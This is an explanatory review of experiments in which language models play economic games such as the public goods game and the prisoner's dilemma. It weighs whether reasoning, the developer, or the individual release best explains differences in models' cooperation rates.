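# Does reasoning or the developer explain selfish play by language models?

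## The games, the models and the three explanations

Language models are computer programs that produce text piece by piece, after training on very large amounts of human writing. For several years researchers have had them play economic games, which are simple decision problems with points at stake that economists use to study how people share and cooperate. The researcher describes the rules in a prompt, the model replies with its choice, and the researcher repeats this many times to measure the cooperation rate, which is the share of decisions in which the model gives up points to benefit others.

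Models differ widely on this measure. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 of them on ten cooperation games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its thinking mode on, cooperated 26.5 per cent of the time. The two models come from different developers, but Gemini also wrote out its reasoning before each answer, while Opus answered directly. Opus is also larger, newer and more expensive than Flash. Any of these differences could account for the gap, and researchers disagree about which one does.

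### Sharing, giving and free-riding

In the dictator game, one player has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. The partner has no say, so the giver doesn't need to guess what the partner will do. The gift is not multiplied, so giving transfers points without creating any. A player who cares only about their own points gives nothing, but people typically give 20 to 30 per cent, according to Affonso's summary.

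The prisoner's dilemma adds both of those complications. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied it at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners deciding whether to confess. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version with points instead of prison terms. Two players start with 100 points each and choose at the same moment whether to keep them or give all 100 to the partner, who receives double. Each player ends with 200 points if both give and 100 if both keep. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the keeper with 300.

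If the partner gives, a player earns 300 by keeping and 200 by giving. If the partner keeps, the player earns 100 by keeping and nothing by giving. Keeping earns more whatever the partner does, so game theorists call it a dominant strategy. (They also call giving "cooperating" and keeping "defecting".) If both players keep, each earns 100, though each would prefer the 200 they would earn if both gave. Neither can earn more by switching alone, because a player who gives while the other keeps earns nothing. An outcome in which no player gains by changing only their own choice is a Nash equilibrium.

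The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group. In Li and Shirado's version, four players start with 100 points each, and each player either puts all 100 into a common pot or keeps them. The experimenter doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, the pot doubles from 400 to 800 and each player ends with 200. If nobody does, each player still has 100. If three contribute, the pot doubles from 300 to 600 and each player gets 150. The fourth player, who is free-riding, also keeps the original 100 and ends with 250. A lone contributor does worst, because the pot doubles from 100 to 200 and the contributor gets back only 50.

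| Other players who contribute | Points if you contribute | Points if you keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping earns a player 50 more points than contributing in every row, so it is the dominant strategy. The game doubles a contribution of 100 points to 200 and returns a quarter of that to the contributor, who loses 50. Each of the other three players also gets 50, so the group as a whole gains 100 points from each contribution.

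*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule. A player's payoff is (e − c) + αC/N, where e is the starting sum, c the player's own contribution, C the total of all contributions, α the multiplier and N the size of the group. Each point contributed returns α/N to the person who contributed it, which is 2/4, or 0.5, in the example. The dilemma exists when α lies between 1 and N, because the group then gains from a contribution while the contributor loses. Affonso ran the game with returns of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, so a player who contributed 100 points would lose 20, 50 or 70 of them. A model that contributes when the return is 0.8 but keeps its points when it is 0.3 may value cooperation equally in both games and be responding only to the larger loss.

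The ultimatum game tests whether a player will give up points to enforce fairness. One player proposes a split of 100 points, the other accepts or rejects it, and rejection leaves both with zero. A responder who cares only about points accepts any positive offer, so the smallest offer a responder will accept measures how much they would give up to punish a stingy partner. Other games let players punish directly. Li and Shirado let a player give up 6 points to take 30 from someone who had failed to share, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let a player use one token to remove three from another player. Punishment creates a second dilemma, since everyone benefits when free-riders start contributing, but each player would prefer that someone else did the punishing.

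### One round and many rounds

Dominance determines a player's best move only when a round has no effect on later ones. In a repeated game, partners can respond in the next round, and a player who looks ahead has to take that into account.

If the other three players in the four-player game contribute until somebody free-rides and then stop for good, contributing earns 200 a round, while keeping earns 250 once and 100 in every later round. Keeping therefore gains 50 now and loses 100 in each later round. If the game continues after each round with probability p, which game theorists call the "shadow of the future", the expected number of later rounds is p/(1 − p). Contributing is the better choice when 100 × p/(1 − p) exceeds 50, which happens when p is above one third. A purely selfish player can therefore cooperate in a repeated game.

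Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, because contributing still only loses points against partners who always keep theirs. Cooperation depends largely on conditional strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Tit for tat won both of Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments for the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

This changes if the players know which round is last. If everyone knows that the game lasts ten rounds, round ten is the same as a one-round game, so the players defect. They can foresee this in round nine, when cooperating can't lead to cooperation later, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. By this argument, called backward induction, selfish, rational players defect in every round.

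The argument is fragile because every player has to be certain that the others are rational, and stay certain even after watching them cooperate for eight rounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a slight chance that the partner will depart from constant defection can make it rational to cooperate for much of the game. Contrary to the argument's prediction, 10 to 20 per cent of people still cooperate in the last round of the human experiments that Affonso cites. In an experiment from *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated with a generous partner in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected, although both took part as reasoning models.

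Small differences in set-up decide which of these arguments applies. Affonso told his models that they would play a stated number of rounds, usually ten, which allows backward induction. Li and Shirado withheld the number of rounds in their repeated game. Even in their single-round games, the prompt described future interaction as "uncertain", so a model could reasonably think the decision might be the first of several, which makes the case for keeping weaker than the table above suggests. Payoffs matter too. In Affonso's harshest prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 7, a lone cooperator 0 and mutual cooperators 3 each. Two players who took turns exploiting each other would average 3.5 each, more than they would earn from steady cooperation, but each would have a cooperation rate of only 50 per cent.

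### Four things that go by the name of reasoning

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Papers use "reasoning" for four different things, only one of which changes the weights.

In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks a chat model that normally answers directly to write out intermediate steps before it decides. Each new piece of text depends on the text before it, so the final answer is based partly on those steps. Li and Shirado did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, requiring a set number of steps and asking again whenever the model produced too many or too few.

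Reasoning training changes a model's weights. The developer gives the model many problems, mostly ones with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming problems. The model writes long attempts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempts that ended in correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are reasoning models trained this way. The same weights produce the model's choices in a public goods game, so training on mathematics could conceivably change how it shares.

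A thinking mode can be turned on or off without changing a model's weights. Li and Shirado ran Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the mode off and then on. This is as clean a comparison as an outsider can make, but it isolates only the effect of using the reasoning stage. A model with a thinking mode has normally already gone through reasoning training, and any change that training made to its character is present in both runs.

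Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort, again without changing the weights. The model still does some reasoning at low effort, so the comparison doesn't include a condition without reasoning.

Many published comparisons change more than one of these at once. Li and Shirado compared GPT-4o with o1, which had both the extra training and the reasoning stage. They assumed that the two models otherwise shared training data and methods because OpenAI released them only seven months apart, in May and December 2024. That may be right, but outsiders can't check it. It can also be unclear which models count as reasoning models. Affonso's catalogue lists three of the 25 models as thinking models. GPT-5 Nano, which had the lowest cooperation rate at 1.5 per cent, is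 not one of them, although OpenAI sells it as a reasoning model with an adjustable effort setting.

### What it means for a factor to explain play

Researchers who write that reasoning or the developer "explains" cooperation can mean two things. They can mean that changing this factor alone changes how a model plays. Turning a thinking mode on and off tests this kind of claim. They can also mean that, across a collection of models, differences in this factor go along with much of the difference in cooperation. Affonso makes the second kind of claim, that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning or generation.

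A factor can have a real effect and still explain little of the spread in cooperation rates. If thinking lowered every model's rate by five points, the effect would hardly show in a spread that runs from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent. A factor can also account statistically for nearly all the spread without having any effect.

In an invented example, company A has two chat models, which cooperate 70 and 60 per cent of the time, and company B has two reasoning models, which cooperate 30 and 20 per cent of the time. The average is 45, and the squared distances of the four models from it add up to 1,700. If each model's rate is replaced with its company's average, 65 or 25, the squared distances add up to 1,600, so the company accounts for 1,600/1,700, or about 94 per cent, of the spread. But sorting the models into chat and reasoning models gives the same two pairs, so reasoning also accounts for 94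 per cent. Company and reasoning are confounded, meaning that they vary together and the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. No further analysis of these four models can separate them, but testing a reasoning model from company A could. A cooperation rate near 65 per cent would point to the company, and a rate near 25 per cent would point to reasoning.

The share of the spread that a factor accounts for also depends on which models the researcher included. If the invented study had covered only chat models, reasoning would have accounted for none of the spread, however strongly it affects play. The design of the experiment can also introduce a confound. Affonso's large, expensive models played only against fixed computer strategies, while the smaller ones also played against one another. Most of the models cooperate more with partners who have just cooperated, so a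 difference in opponents could by itself change their cooperation rates.

The developer explanation is also harder to test, because an experimenter can turn a model's thinking on or off but cannot hold the model fixed and change the company that made it. "Developer" stands for many choices about data, human feedback, written principles and much else. To show that the developer explains play in the first sense, an experimenter would have to find the choice responsible and change it. Affonso accepts that observational data like his cannot identify the mechanism.

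### The three explanations

The first explanation is that reasoning makes models selfish. Developers train chat models to please and help people, so the models share by default. Reasoning through the payoffs before answering leads a model to the dominant choice, which is to keep. The best-known evidence is Li and Shirado's comparison of chat and reasoning models from four developers. If the explanation is right, the same model should cooperate less when it reasons, whichever company trained it.

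The second explanation is that a model's attitude to sharing comes from its developer's training. After a model has learned from raw text, its developer trains it further to prefer some kinds of reply to others, and companies use different methods and standards for this. Anthropic, for instance, uses a written list of principles, a method it calls constitutional AI. On this view, a company's models should resemble one another whether or not they reason. The main support for this explanation is Affonso's comparison of 25 models.

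The third explanation is that each release has its own disposition. A company releases models of different sizes and changes its training from one version to the next. Two models from one product line may then differ as much as two from rival companies, and last year's model is a poor guide to how this year's will play.

The three explanations are not mutually exclusive. Reasoning could lower cooperation in one company's models and have no effect on another's, or a company's influence could be strong in its large models and weak in its small ones. But the explanations suggest different ways to predict how an untested model will play. Someone who believes the first would ask whether the model reasons before answering, and someone who believes the second would look up how the developer's other models play. Someone who believes the third could do little except run the games.

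## The case that reasoning makes models selfish

Most of the case that reasoning makes models selfish rests on two papers from 2025. Li and Shirado, of Carnegie Mellon University, found support for it in three experiments, which they presented that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a longer game in which players could punish one another.

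### GPT-4o with and without written steps

The first experiment tested one chat model, GPT-4o, in a four-player public goods game, in which a player who contributes loses 50 points whatever the others do. Each condition had 100 trials. GPT-4o contributed in 96 trials when it answered in a single step. When Li and Shirado made it write five or six reasoning steps first, the cooperation rate fell by about 60 per cent. Longer chains didn't restore it, and with 15 steps GPT-4o contributed in 33 trials.

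They also tried reflection, in which a model reviews its own first answer. After GPT-4o answered, it received one more instruction: "Reflect on your previous response. Consider the outcomes and respond again." This lowered cooperation by 57.7 per cent, from 96 contributions in 100 trials to about 40. The result is hard to interpret because a chat model may take a request to answer again as a hint that its first answer was wrong. GPT-4o also contributed so often at first that almost any changed answer would be a switch to keeping. Li and Shirado report no control condition in which GPT-4o answered twice without the instruction to consider the outcomes.

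The chain-of-thought result also raises the question of where the selfishness came from. Li and Shirado print the steps from one five-step trial. GPT-4o clarified its objective, analysed the consequences of contributing and then of keeping, compared the outcomes, and finally considered uncertainty and "maximizing self-interest". In their earlier preprint, the last step includes the words "ensure self-interest". GPT-4o introduced this goal itself, since the rules of the game only describe the payoffs and state that everything else, including which strategies are preferable, is uncertain.

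That weakens the idea that the model reasoned its way to selfishness. Keeping earns the player 50 points more, but contributing earns the group 100 points more, so the player can't choose by arithmetic until it has decided whose points to count. If this objection is right, the experiment measured how often GPT-4o assumes it should count only its own. Li and Shirado could reply that nobody told it to assume this, and that it almost never acted on the assumption until it had to write out steps. That reply is enough if they claim only that asking for reasoning lowers cooperation. But GPT-4o may have treated a request for step-by-step analysis as a request to solve a textbook exercise, where players by convention care only about their own payoffs. One printed example can't show how common this was. Li and Shirado have published their data, so someone could count the trials in which GPT-4o wrote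 down a selfish goal.

### Ten models in six games

The second experiment compared released models with and without reasoning. The preprint had four pairs, and the EMNLP version added a fifth from Alibaba. The OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek pairs each consist of a chat model and a separate reasoning model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B are single models, which Li and Shirado ran with the thinking mode off and then on. Every model played each of the six games 100 times. The table gives the results for the three cooperation games.

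| Developer | Model | Dictator game: average share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated, of 100 | Public goods game: contributed, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 49.6% | 95 | 96 |
| OpenAI | o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 16 | 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 96 | 100 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7% | 3 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 48.8% | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek | R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 0 | 0 |
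| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 41.0% | 100 | 99 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 32.1% | 96 | 93 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-30B, thinking off | 50.0% | 100 | 64 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-30B, thinking on | 9.9% | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning version cooperated less in all 15 comparisons, which covered five pairs of models in three games. Fourteen of the differences are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The exception is DeepSeek's pair in the prisoner's dilemma, where the chat model cooperated so rarely that the reasoning model could hardly cooperate less.

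The comparison may even understate the effect of reasoning. Li and Shirado let the models answer in free text, so a chat model could work through the payoffs before naming its choice. They acknowledge that chat models sometimes produce answers that look reasoned. If DeepSeek-V3 did this often, its 3 cooperative choices in 100 might not show how a model plays without reasoning.

The order of the options may have had the opposite effect and exaggerated some of the drops. In the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and both games of direct punishment, the public-spirited choice was always Option A. Gemini 2.0 Flash picked Option A in 396 of its 400 trials in those four games, which could reflect either public spirit or a habit of picking whatever comes first. Li and Shirado list this bias among their limitations and recommend that future experiments shuffle the options. The bias can't explain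 everything, because GPT-4o chose Option A in only 13 of 100 trials when it could punish a partner who had given it nothing. Every reasoning version also gave less in the dictator game, where the model names a number and there are no options to order. But the drops there were smaller. Google's reasoning model gave 18 points less than its chat model in the dictator game, while its cooperation fell by 93 and 98 points in the two cooperation games with lettered options.

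The pattern was less regular in the punishment games. When the model had given points and its partner had kept its own, the reasoning version punished less often in all five pairs. When the model watched one stranger take points from another, o1 punished in 59 of 100 trials and GPT-4o in 98, and the reasoning versions from Google and Alibaba also punished less than their chat counterparts. DeepSeek's R1 and Claude with thinking on punished in all 100 trials, slightly more often than their chat counterparts, and also required larger offers in the ultimatum game. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning reliably lowers cooperation, while its effect on punishment depends on the model and the game.

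### Mixed groups over ten rounds

Li and Shirado then tested whether defecting at least earns more points. They formed groups of four in every mixture from all GPT-4o to all o1, and each mixture played the ten-round public goods game 100 times. After each round, they told each player how many others had contributed and how much it had earned, and gave it a new 100 points.

Groups made up entirely of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and groups made up entirely of o1 earned 740. These totals must exclude the points that players received at the start of each round, since a group that never contributed would otherwise have finished with 4,000. Each contribution adds 100 points to the group's wealth, and four players have 40 chances to contribute in ten rounds, so a group can gain at most 4,000. GPT-4o therefore contributed about 98 per cent of the time, and o1 about 18 per cent. The earnings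 follow directly from these contribution rates, so they aren't separate evidence that the models differ.

The mixed groups are more informative. In groups with two copies of each model, cooperation began at 57.5 per cent, the average of GPT-4o's 95 and o1's 20, and then settled below 50. GPT-4o's contributions declined over time when it played with o1, and declined faster in groups with more copies of o1. Meanwhile, o1 contributed slightly more than it did in groups made up only of o1. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, especially in the early rounds, because it kept its points and collected a share of GPT-4o's contributions. But each additional copy of o1 lowered the group's total earnings, which eventually reduced the advantage of defecting.

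This experiment involved only OpenAI's pair of models. It also shows that GPT-4o's high cooperation rate in the one-shot game depended on having no experience with its partners. After a few rounds with free-riders, GPT-4o cooperated conditionally.

### Seven copies with the power to punish

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues built their experiment on a 2006 study by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, in which people could choose whether to join a group with punishments. In the new version, seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every copy chose between two groups, only one of which let members reward or punish each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. Each copy then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and split it equally among the group's members.

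Members of the group with sanctions had another 20 tokens to spend on them and kept whatever they didn't spend. Spending one token could add one token to another member's payoff or take away three. If all seven copies joined this group, contributed everything and spent nothing on sanctions, each finished the round with 52 tokens. If they contributed nothing instead, each finished with 40. With all seven in one group, each contributed token returned 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to its contributor. The researchers didn't tell the models what to aim for, and the copies couldn't talk to each other. Each copy could see its own last five rounds and anonymous figures for the other copies.

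Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding. The results for the four chat models and two of the reasoning models were as follows.

| Model | Developer | Average contribution, of 20 tokens | Free-riding decisions | Choices of the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% |
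| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | OpenAI | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | OpenAI | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% |

The people in the 2006 study contributed 18.3 tokens on average, about as many as Llama. They kept order mainly by punishing, while every model handed out more rewards than punishments. The o1-preview row deserves less weight than the others because the researchers ran only one game with it, in which the seven copies influenced one another. They ran only one because the model was expensive.

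The models followed four patterns over the 15 rounds. All four chat models became more cooperative. The copies of o1-mini contributed less and less until cooperation collapsed. The third pattern was no change. For example, copies of o3-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, put in 10 tokens round after round at medium effort. Finally, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort were unstable.

The written reasons of individual copies show how the patterns diverged. A copy of Llama and a copy of o1-mini both joined the group with sanctions in round one and contributed 10 tokens. Llama's copy raised its contribution to 18 by round three and 20 by round six, explaining that this would "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". Other copies punished o1-mini's copy in the first round, and it lost about 11 tokens. It then moved to the group without sanctions and contributed nothing,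 writing that this "allows me to maximize my own payoff". By round ten it noted that the others were contributing little or nothing either.

One copy of o1-preview left the group with sanctions because the other group guaranteed 40 tokens a round. It then returned and earned 66 tokens in round nine through contributions and mutual rewards, but later left again. In round 14 it correctly worked out that if it were alone in the group with sanctions, it would profit from contributing, since the whole multiplied pot would come back to it.

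To compare reasons on a larger scale, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the models' explanations into 15 categories. When deciding how much to contribute, the models that grew more cooperative appealed to cooperation in 91.5 per cent of their explanations and to free-riding in 0.1 per cent, while o1-mini did so in 28.1 and 28.3 per cent. o1-mini also mentioned Nash equilibrium or similar ideas in 35.9 per cent of its explanations, against 3.6 per cent for the cooperative models. But when choosing a group, both mentioned maximising their own payoff about equally often, in 94.2 per cent of explanations for the cooperative models and 94.5 per cent for o1-mini. Llama appears to have contributed because it expected to earn more by doing so, through the other copies' later contributions and rewards. If so, the models differed less in whether they cared about their own tokens than in how many rounds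 ahead they looked and how they expected the others to respond.

The models' written reasons also count against the idea that any reasoning lowers cooperation. The prompts told every model, including the chat models, to write its reasoning before choosing, and to "reason deeply" when choosing a group. GPT-4o did so and never free-rode in this repeated game, but in Li and Shirado's first experiment it contributed in only a third of trials after writing 15 steps. DeepSeek-V3, which defected in 97 of Li and Shirado's 100 one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, never free-rode here either. The two set-ups differ in many ways, including visible histories, the chance of rewards and contributions of any size from 0 to 20, so it's hard to know which difference protected cooperation.

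All the reasoning models in this study came from OpenAI, so their free-riding could come from reasoning training in general or from something particular to how OpenAI trained o1-mini and o1-preview. The company alone can't be the cause, because OpenAI's chat models played the same game without free-riding.

The researchers also tested whether the result held under different rules, using Llama and o1-mini. Llama contributed between 86 and 95 per cent of its tokens under every set of rules, and o1-mini remained the heavier free-rider throughout. Describing the game as a community project, with "investments" in place of contributions, cut o1-mini's free-riding from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5 reduces the loss from contributing, so a player weighing losses against gains would be expected to contribute more, if anything, but o1-mini's average contribution fell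 to 1.4 tokens. Each variation ran only once, however, and o1-mini's results varied so much between runs of the original game that the drop in contributions may be due to chance.

### Why reasoning might end in defection

The simplest explanation of these results is that step-by-step reasoning finds the dominant strategy and stops there. In the four-player game, a model that checks each possibility finds that keeping its points always earns it 50 more, and it can stop at what looks like a proof. To decide to cooperate, it would have to consider that the other three players may be reasoning the same way, or that they may be able to respond in later rounds. Li and Shirado's prompts don't rule out later rounds, so neither possibility is far-fetched. A chat model that answers immediately doesn't get as far as the proof and falls back on habits from its training.

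Li and Shirado's preprint suggests that the "greed" of reasoning models may come from the history of reasoning techniques, some of which researchers developed to beat human experts at games such as poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. On this view, the models inherited a habit of treating every problem as a contest. Developers train chat models, by contrast, on feedback from people who tend to prefer considerate, cooperative answers. The EMNLP paper adds that developers judge reasoning models on tests, such as board games and exams, that reward outperforming others.

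The part about feedback is plausible, but the part about poker is weaker, since nobody loses when a model solves an equation during reasoning training. A simpler possibility is that this training rewards finding the single correct answer, and the standard textbook answer to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. Li and Shirado offer their account only as a possible high-level explanation. They also point out that a model could in principle notice the immediate gain from free-riding, then reason about the longer run and choose to cooperate instead.

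*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* later found that newer reasoning models playing repeated games cooperated 91.2 per cent of the time with generous partners and 17.7 per cent of the time with extortionate ones. A model wouldn't do this if its analysis always stopped at the dominant strategy.

Some of Li and Shirado's own results also fit the mechanism badly. DeepSeek's R1 never contributed to the pot, but it gave away 27.6 per cent of its points in the dictator game, where keeping everything earns the most. It also gave up 6 points to punish a stranger's theft in all 100 trials. A player that always took the dominant option would have done neither. Similarly, o1 cooperated in only 16 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas but gave away 42 per cent on average in the dictator game.

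### The human parallel

Li and Shirado took their title from "Spontaneous giving and calculated greed", a 2012 *Nature* paper by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak. In their main experiment, people played an anonymous four-player public goods game, and those who had to decide quickly contributed more than those who had to wait. As Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester summarise it in *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* (2014), Rand and his colleagues proposed that people develop cooperative intuitions because cooperation usually benefits them in daily life, and that they become selfish only when they stop to think. Psychologists call this a dual-process account because it attributes behaviour to two systems, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and deliberate. In Li and Shirado's analogy, chat models give the intuitive answer and reasoning models the deliberate one.

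The human finding hasn't held up well. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's experiments found no effect of time pressure. The *Registered replication report* (2017) combined 21 new runs of the original experiment, whose methods the laboratories had fixed in advance. Among people who obeyed the time limits, the only ones included in the 2012 paper's analysis, the hurried group contributed 10.4 percentage points more than the delayed group, compared with 15.3 in the original.

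Leaving out the people who disobeyed makes that comparison unreliable. Slow deciders drop out of the hurried group and impatient people drop out of the delayed group, so the remaining groups contain different kinds of people. If quick deciders are more generous, the hurried group will contribute more even if the time limit changed nobody's decision. The report concluded that its results, including an analysis of all participants, were consistent with this selection and with time pressure having no effect.

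Other tests have had mixed results. *Rethinking spontaneous giving*, by Capraro and Cococcioni (2016), argued that the earlier experiments hadn't captured intuition, because people could think for as long as they liked on the instruction screen before a ten-second limit began. When Capraro and Cococcioni put the limit on the instruction screen itself, time pressure lowered cooperation. In 2019 *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis* reported no significant effect. *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* found that time pressure did raise cooperation when the instructions presented the game as a competition. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reported what it described as the first support for the hypothesis from researchers outside the original group. By its count, outside groups had run 12 of the 27 earlier experiments on decision time,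 and none of the 12 had found that time pressure raised cooperation.

Li and Shirado acknowledge that the human research is disputed. The models' results don't depend on it, since GPT-4o's contributions fell from 96 to 33 whether or not people are more generous when rushed. But without a solid human effect, the parallel with people gives no independent reason to believe the dual-process explanation of the models' behavior.

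The model experiment raises a smaller version of the dispute over excluded participants, because Li and Shirado left out GPT-4o's answers when they had the wrong number of steps. If those answers tended to be cooperative, the reported drop in cooperation is slightly too large. Li and Shirado say the problem was occasional, so it is unlikely to explain a 63-point drop.

### Reading the results by developer

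The main weakness of comparing finished models is that two models from one company, such as GPT-4o and o1, can differ in more than reasoning. This problem doesn't apply to Claude and Qwen, because each was tested with thinking on and off using the same weights. In the prisoner's dilemma, turning thinking on lowered Claude's cooperation only from 100 to 96, but Qwen's from 100 to 0.

The other pairs were just as uneven. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 79 points for OpenAI and 93 for Google, but by only 3 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's small drop means little, because its chat model, V3, cooperated in only 3 trials out of 100 and R1 could go no lower than zero. Claude could have fallen by 100 points and fell by 4, which is evidence that reasoning needn't make a model defect. Even with thinking on, Claude cooperated 32 times as often as V3. For Claude and DeepSeek, the developer was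 a better predictor of how a model would play than whether it reasoned.

By the rough method used in the invented example of two companies, the developer explains slightly more of the spread among the ten models than the split into chat and reasoning models does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the developer accounts for 43 per cent of the spread, and the split between chat models (which average 79) and reasoning models (23) accounts for 36 per cent. In the public goods game, the figures are 44 and 40 per cent.

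But the comparison favours the developer, because five averages can fit ten numbers more closely than two can. Sorting ten numbers at random into five pairs would explain, on average, 4/9 (44 per cent) of their spread, and sorting them into two groups of five would explain 1/9 (11 per cent). Grouping by developer therefore explains no more than random pairs would, while the split into chat and reasoning models explains about three times as much as chance. With ten models, even that advantage is uncertain, and two models per developer are too few to show whether a developer's models resemble one another. Measuring that would take several chat models and several reasoning models from each developer.

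## The case that the developer sets the disposition

Affonso's study comes closer to that. His 25 models include eight from OpenAI, six each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek and one each from Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. He calls the developer the "dominant predictor" of how much a model cooperates.

### Two designs in one dataset

The models played 38 games, ten of which measure cooperation. Seven are versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game with different payoffs. In the commons dilemma, players harvest from a shared stock, and everyone gets nothing if they take more than 70 units in total. In the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, which tempts each person to order the expensive dish. In the El Farol bar game, going to the bar beats staying at home only if fewer than 60 per cent of the players go, so it's hard to say which choice is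 cooperative. The other 28 games cover coordination, fairness, trust, bargaining, auctions, risk and strategic reasoning.

Each prompt gave the rules, the full history of earlier rounds and a request for a choice. Affonso labelled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, and shuffled both the letters and the order of the options. A habit of picking the first option may have exaggerated some of the differences Li and Shirado found, but because of the shuffling it can't explain the differences Affonso found.

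He ran two designs because frontier models, the companies' most capable, cost 10 to 30 times as much per trial as the cheap ones. In the first, 16 models, most of them cheap, played each other, copies of themselves and a set of fixed computer strategies, with five trials for each combination of game and opponent. In the second, nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies, with one trial per combination. The 13 fixed strategies for the prisoner's dilemma included always cooperating, always defecting, tit for tat and "grim trigger", which cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects for good.

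The most striking results concern the nine frontier models, which account for only 3,937 of the 51,906 trials. Each model's cooperation rate is based on 56 to 90 games. With one trial per combination, these counts would be equal if every model had played every combination, so the nine can't have faced exactly the same mix of games and opponents.

### Similar skill, unequal cooperation

The models differed little in games that reward skill. Affonso compared the spread of scores using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. It was 0.06 for coordination, where the models scored between 0.62 and 0.85, and 0.11 for strategic depth, where they scored between 0.54 and 0.90. He measured strategic depth with games such as guessing two-thirds of the group's average guess. The same calculation for the cooperation rates below gives about 0.52.

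| Developer | Cooperation rate of each model, in per cent | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 71.5; Sonnet 4.6: 70.9; Opus 4.5: 70.4; Sonnet 4.5: 69.0; Haiku 4.5: 39.8; Haiku 4.5 with thinking: 39.3 | 60.2 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 Flash: 49.4 | 49.4 |
| Mistral | Ministral 14B: 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 56.8; 3 Pro: 56.2; 3.1 Pro: 35.7; 2.5 Flash: 28.5; 2.5 Flash with thinking: 26.5; 2.0 Flash: 8.3 | 35.3 |
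| DeepSeek | R1: 36.6; V3: 31.0 | 33.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 53.7; GPT-4o Mini: 50.3; GPT-5.4: 48.4; GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5; GPT-5.3: 23.0; GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1; GPT-5 Mini: 6.3; GPT-5 Nano: 1.5 | 29.6 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3 70B: 19.9 | 19.9 |

The 70-point difference between the cooperation rates of GPT-5 Nano and Opus 4.6 is a more useful figure than the 48-fold divergence Affonso describes, because the ratio depends mostly on how close the lowest rate is to zero. If GPT-5 Nano had cooperated 3 per cent of the time, the ratio would have halved, though the model would have behaved almost identically.

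Cooperation also didn't predict every other kind of generosity. Models that often cooperated didn't demand less when they bargained over money. Llama cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time, but it scored 0.59 in the trust games, where a player sends tokens to a partner who may or may not return some. That is slightly above the average of 0.57 for Anthropic's models. Llama also contributed the most of the chat models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested. A single cooperation rate from one set of games is weak evidence that a model has what Affonso calls a "strategic personality".

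### How Claude differs in repeated games

The best evidence that developers influence their models' behavior is the similarity of the four frontier Claude models. Their rates lie within 2.5 points of one another, while OpenAI's three frontier models range from 23.0 to 53.7 and Google's two are 20 points apart. Each Claude rate has a margin of error of about seven or eight points, so the true rates could differ by more than 2.5 points, but all four are well above those of every other frontier model.

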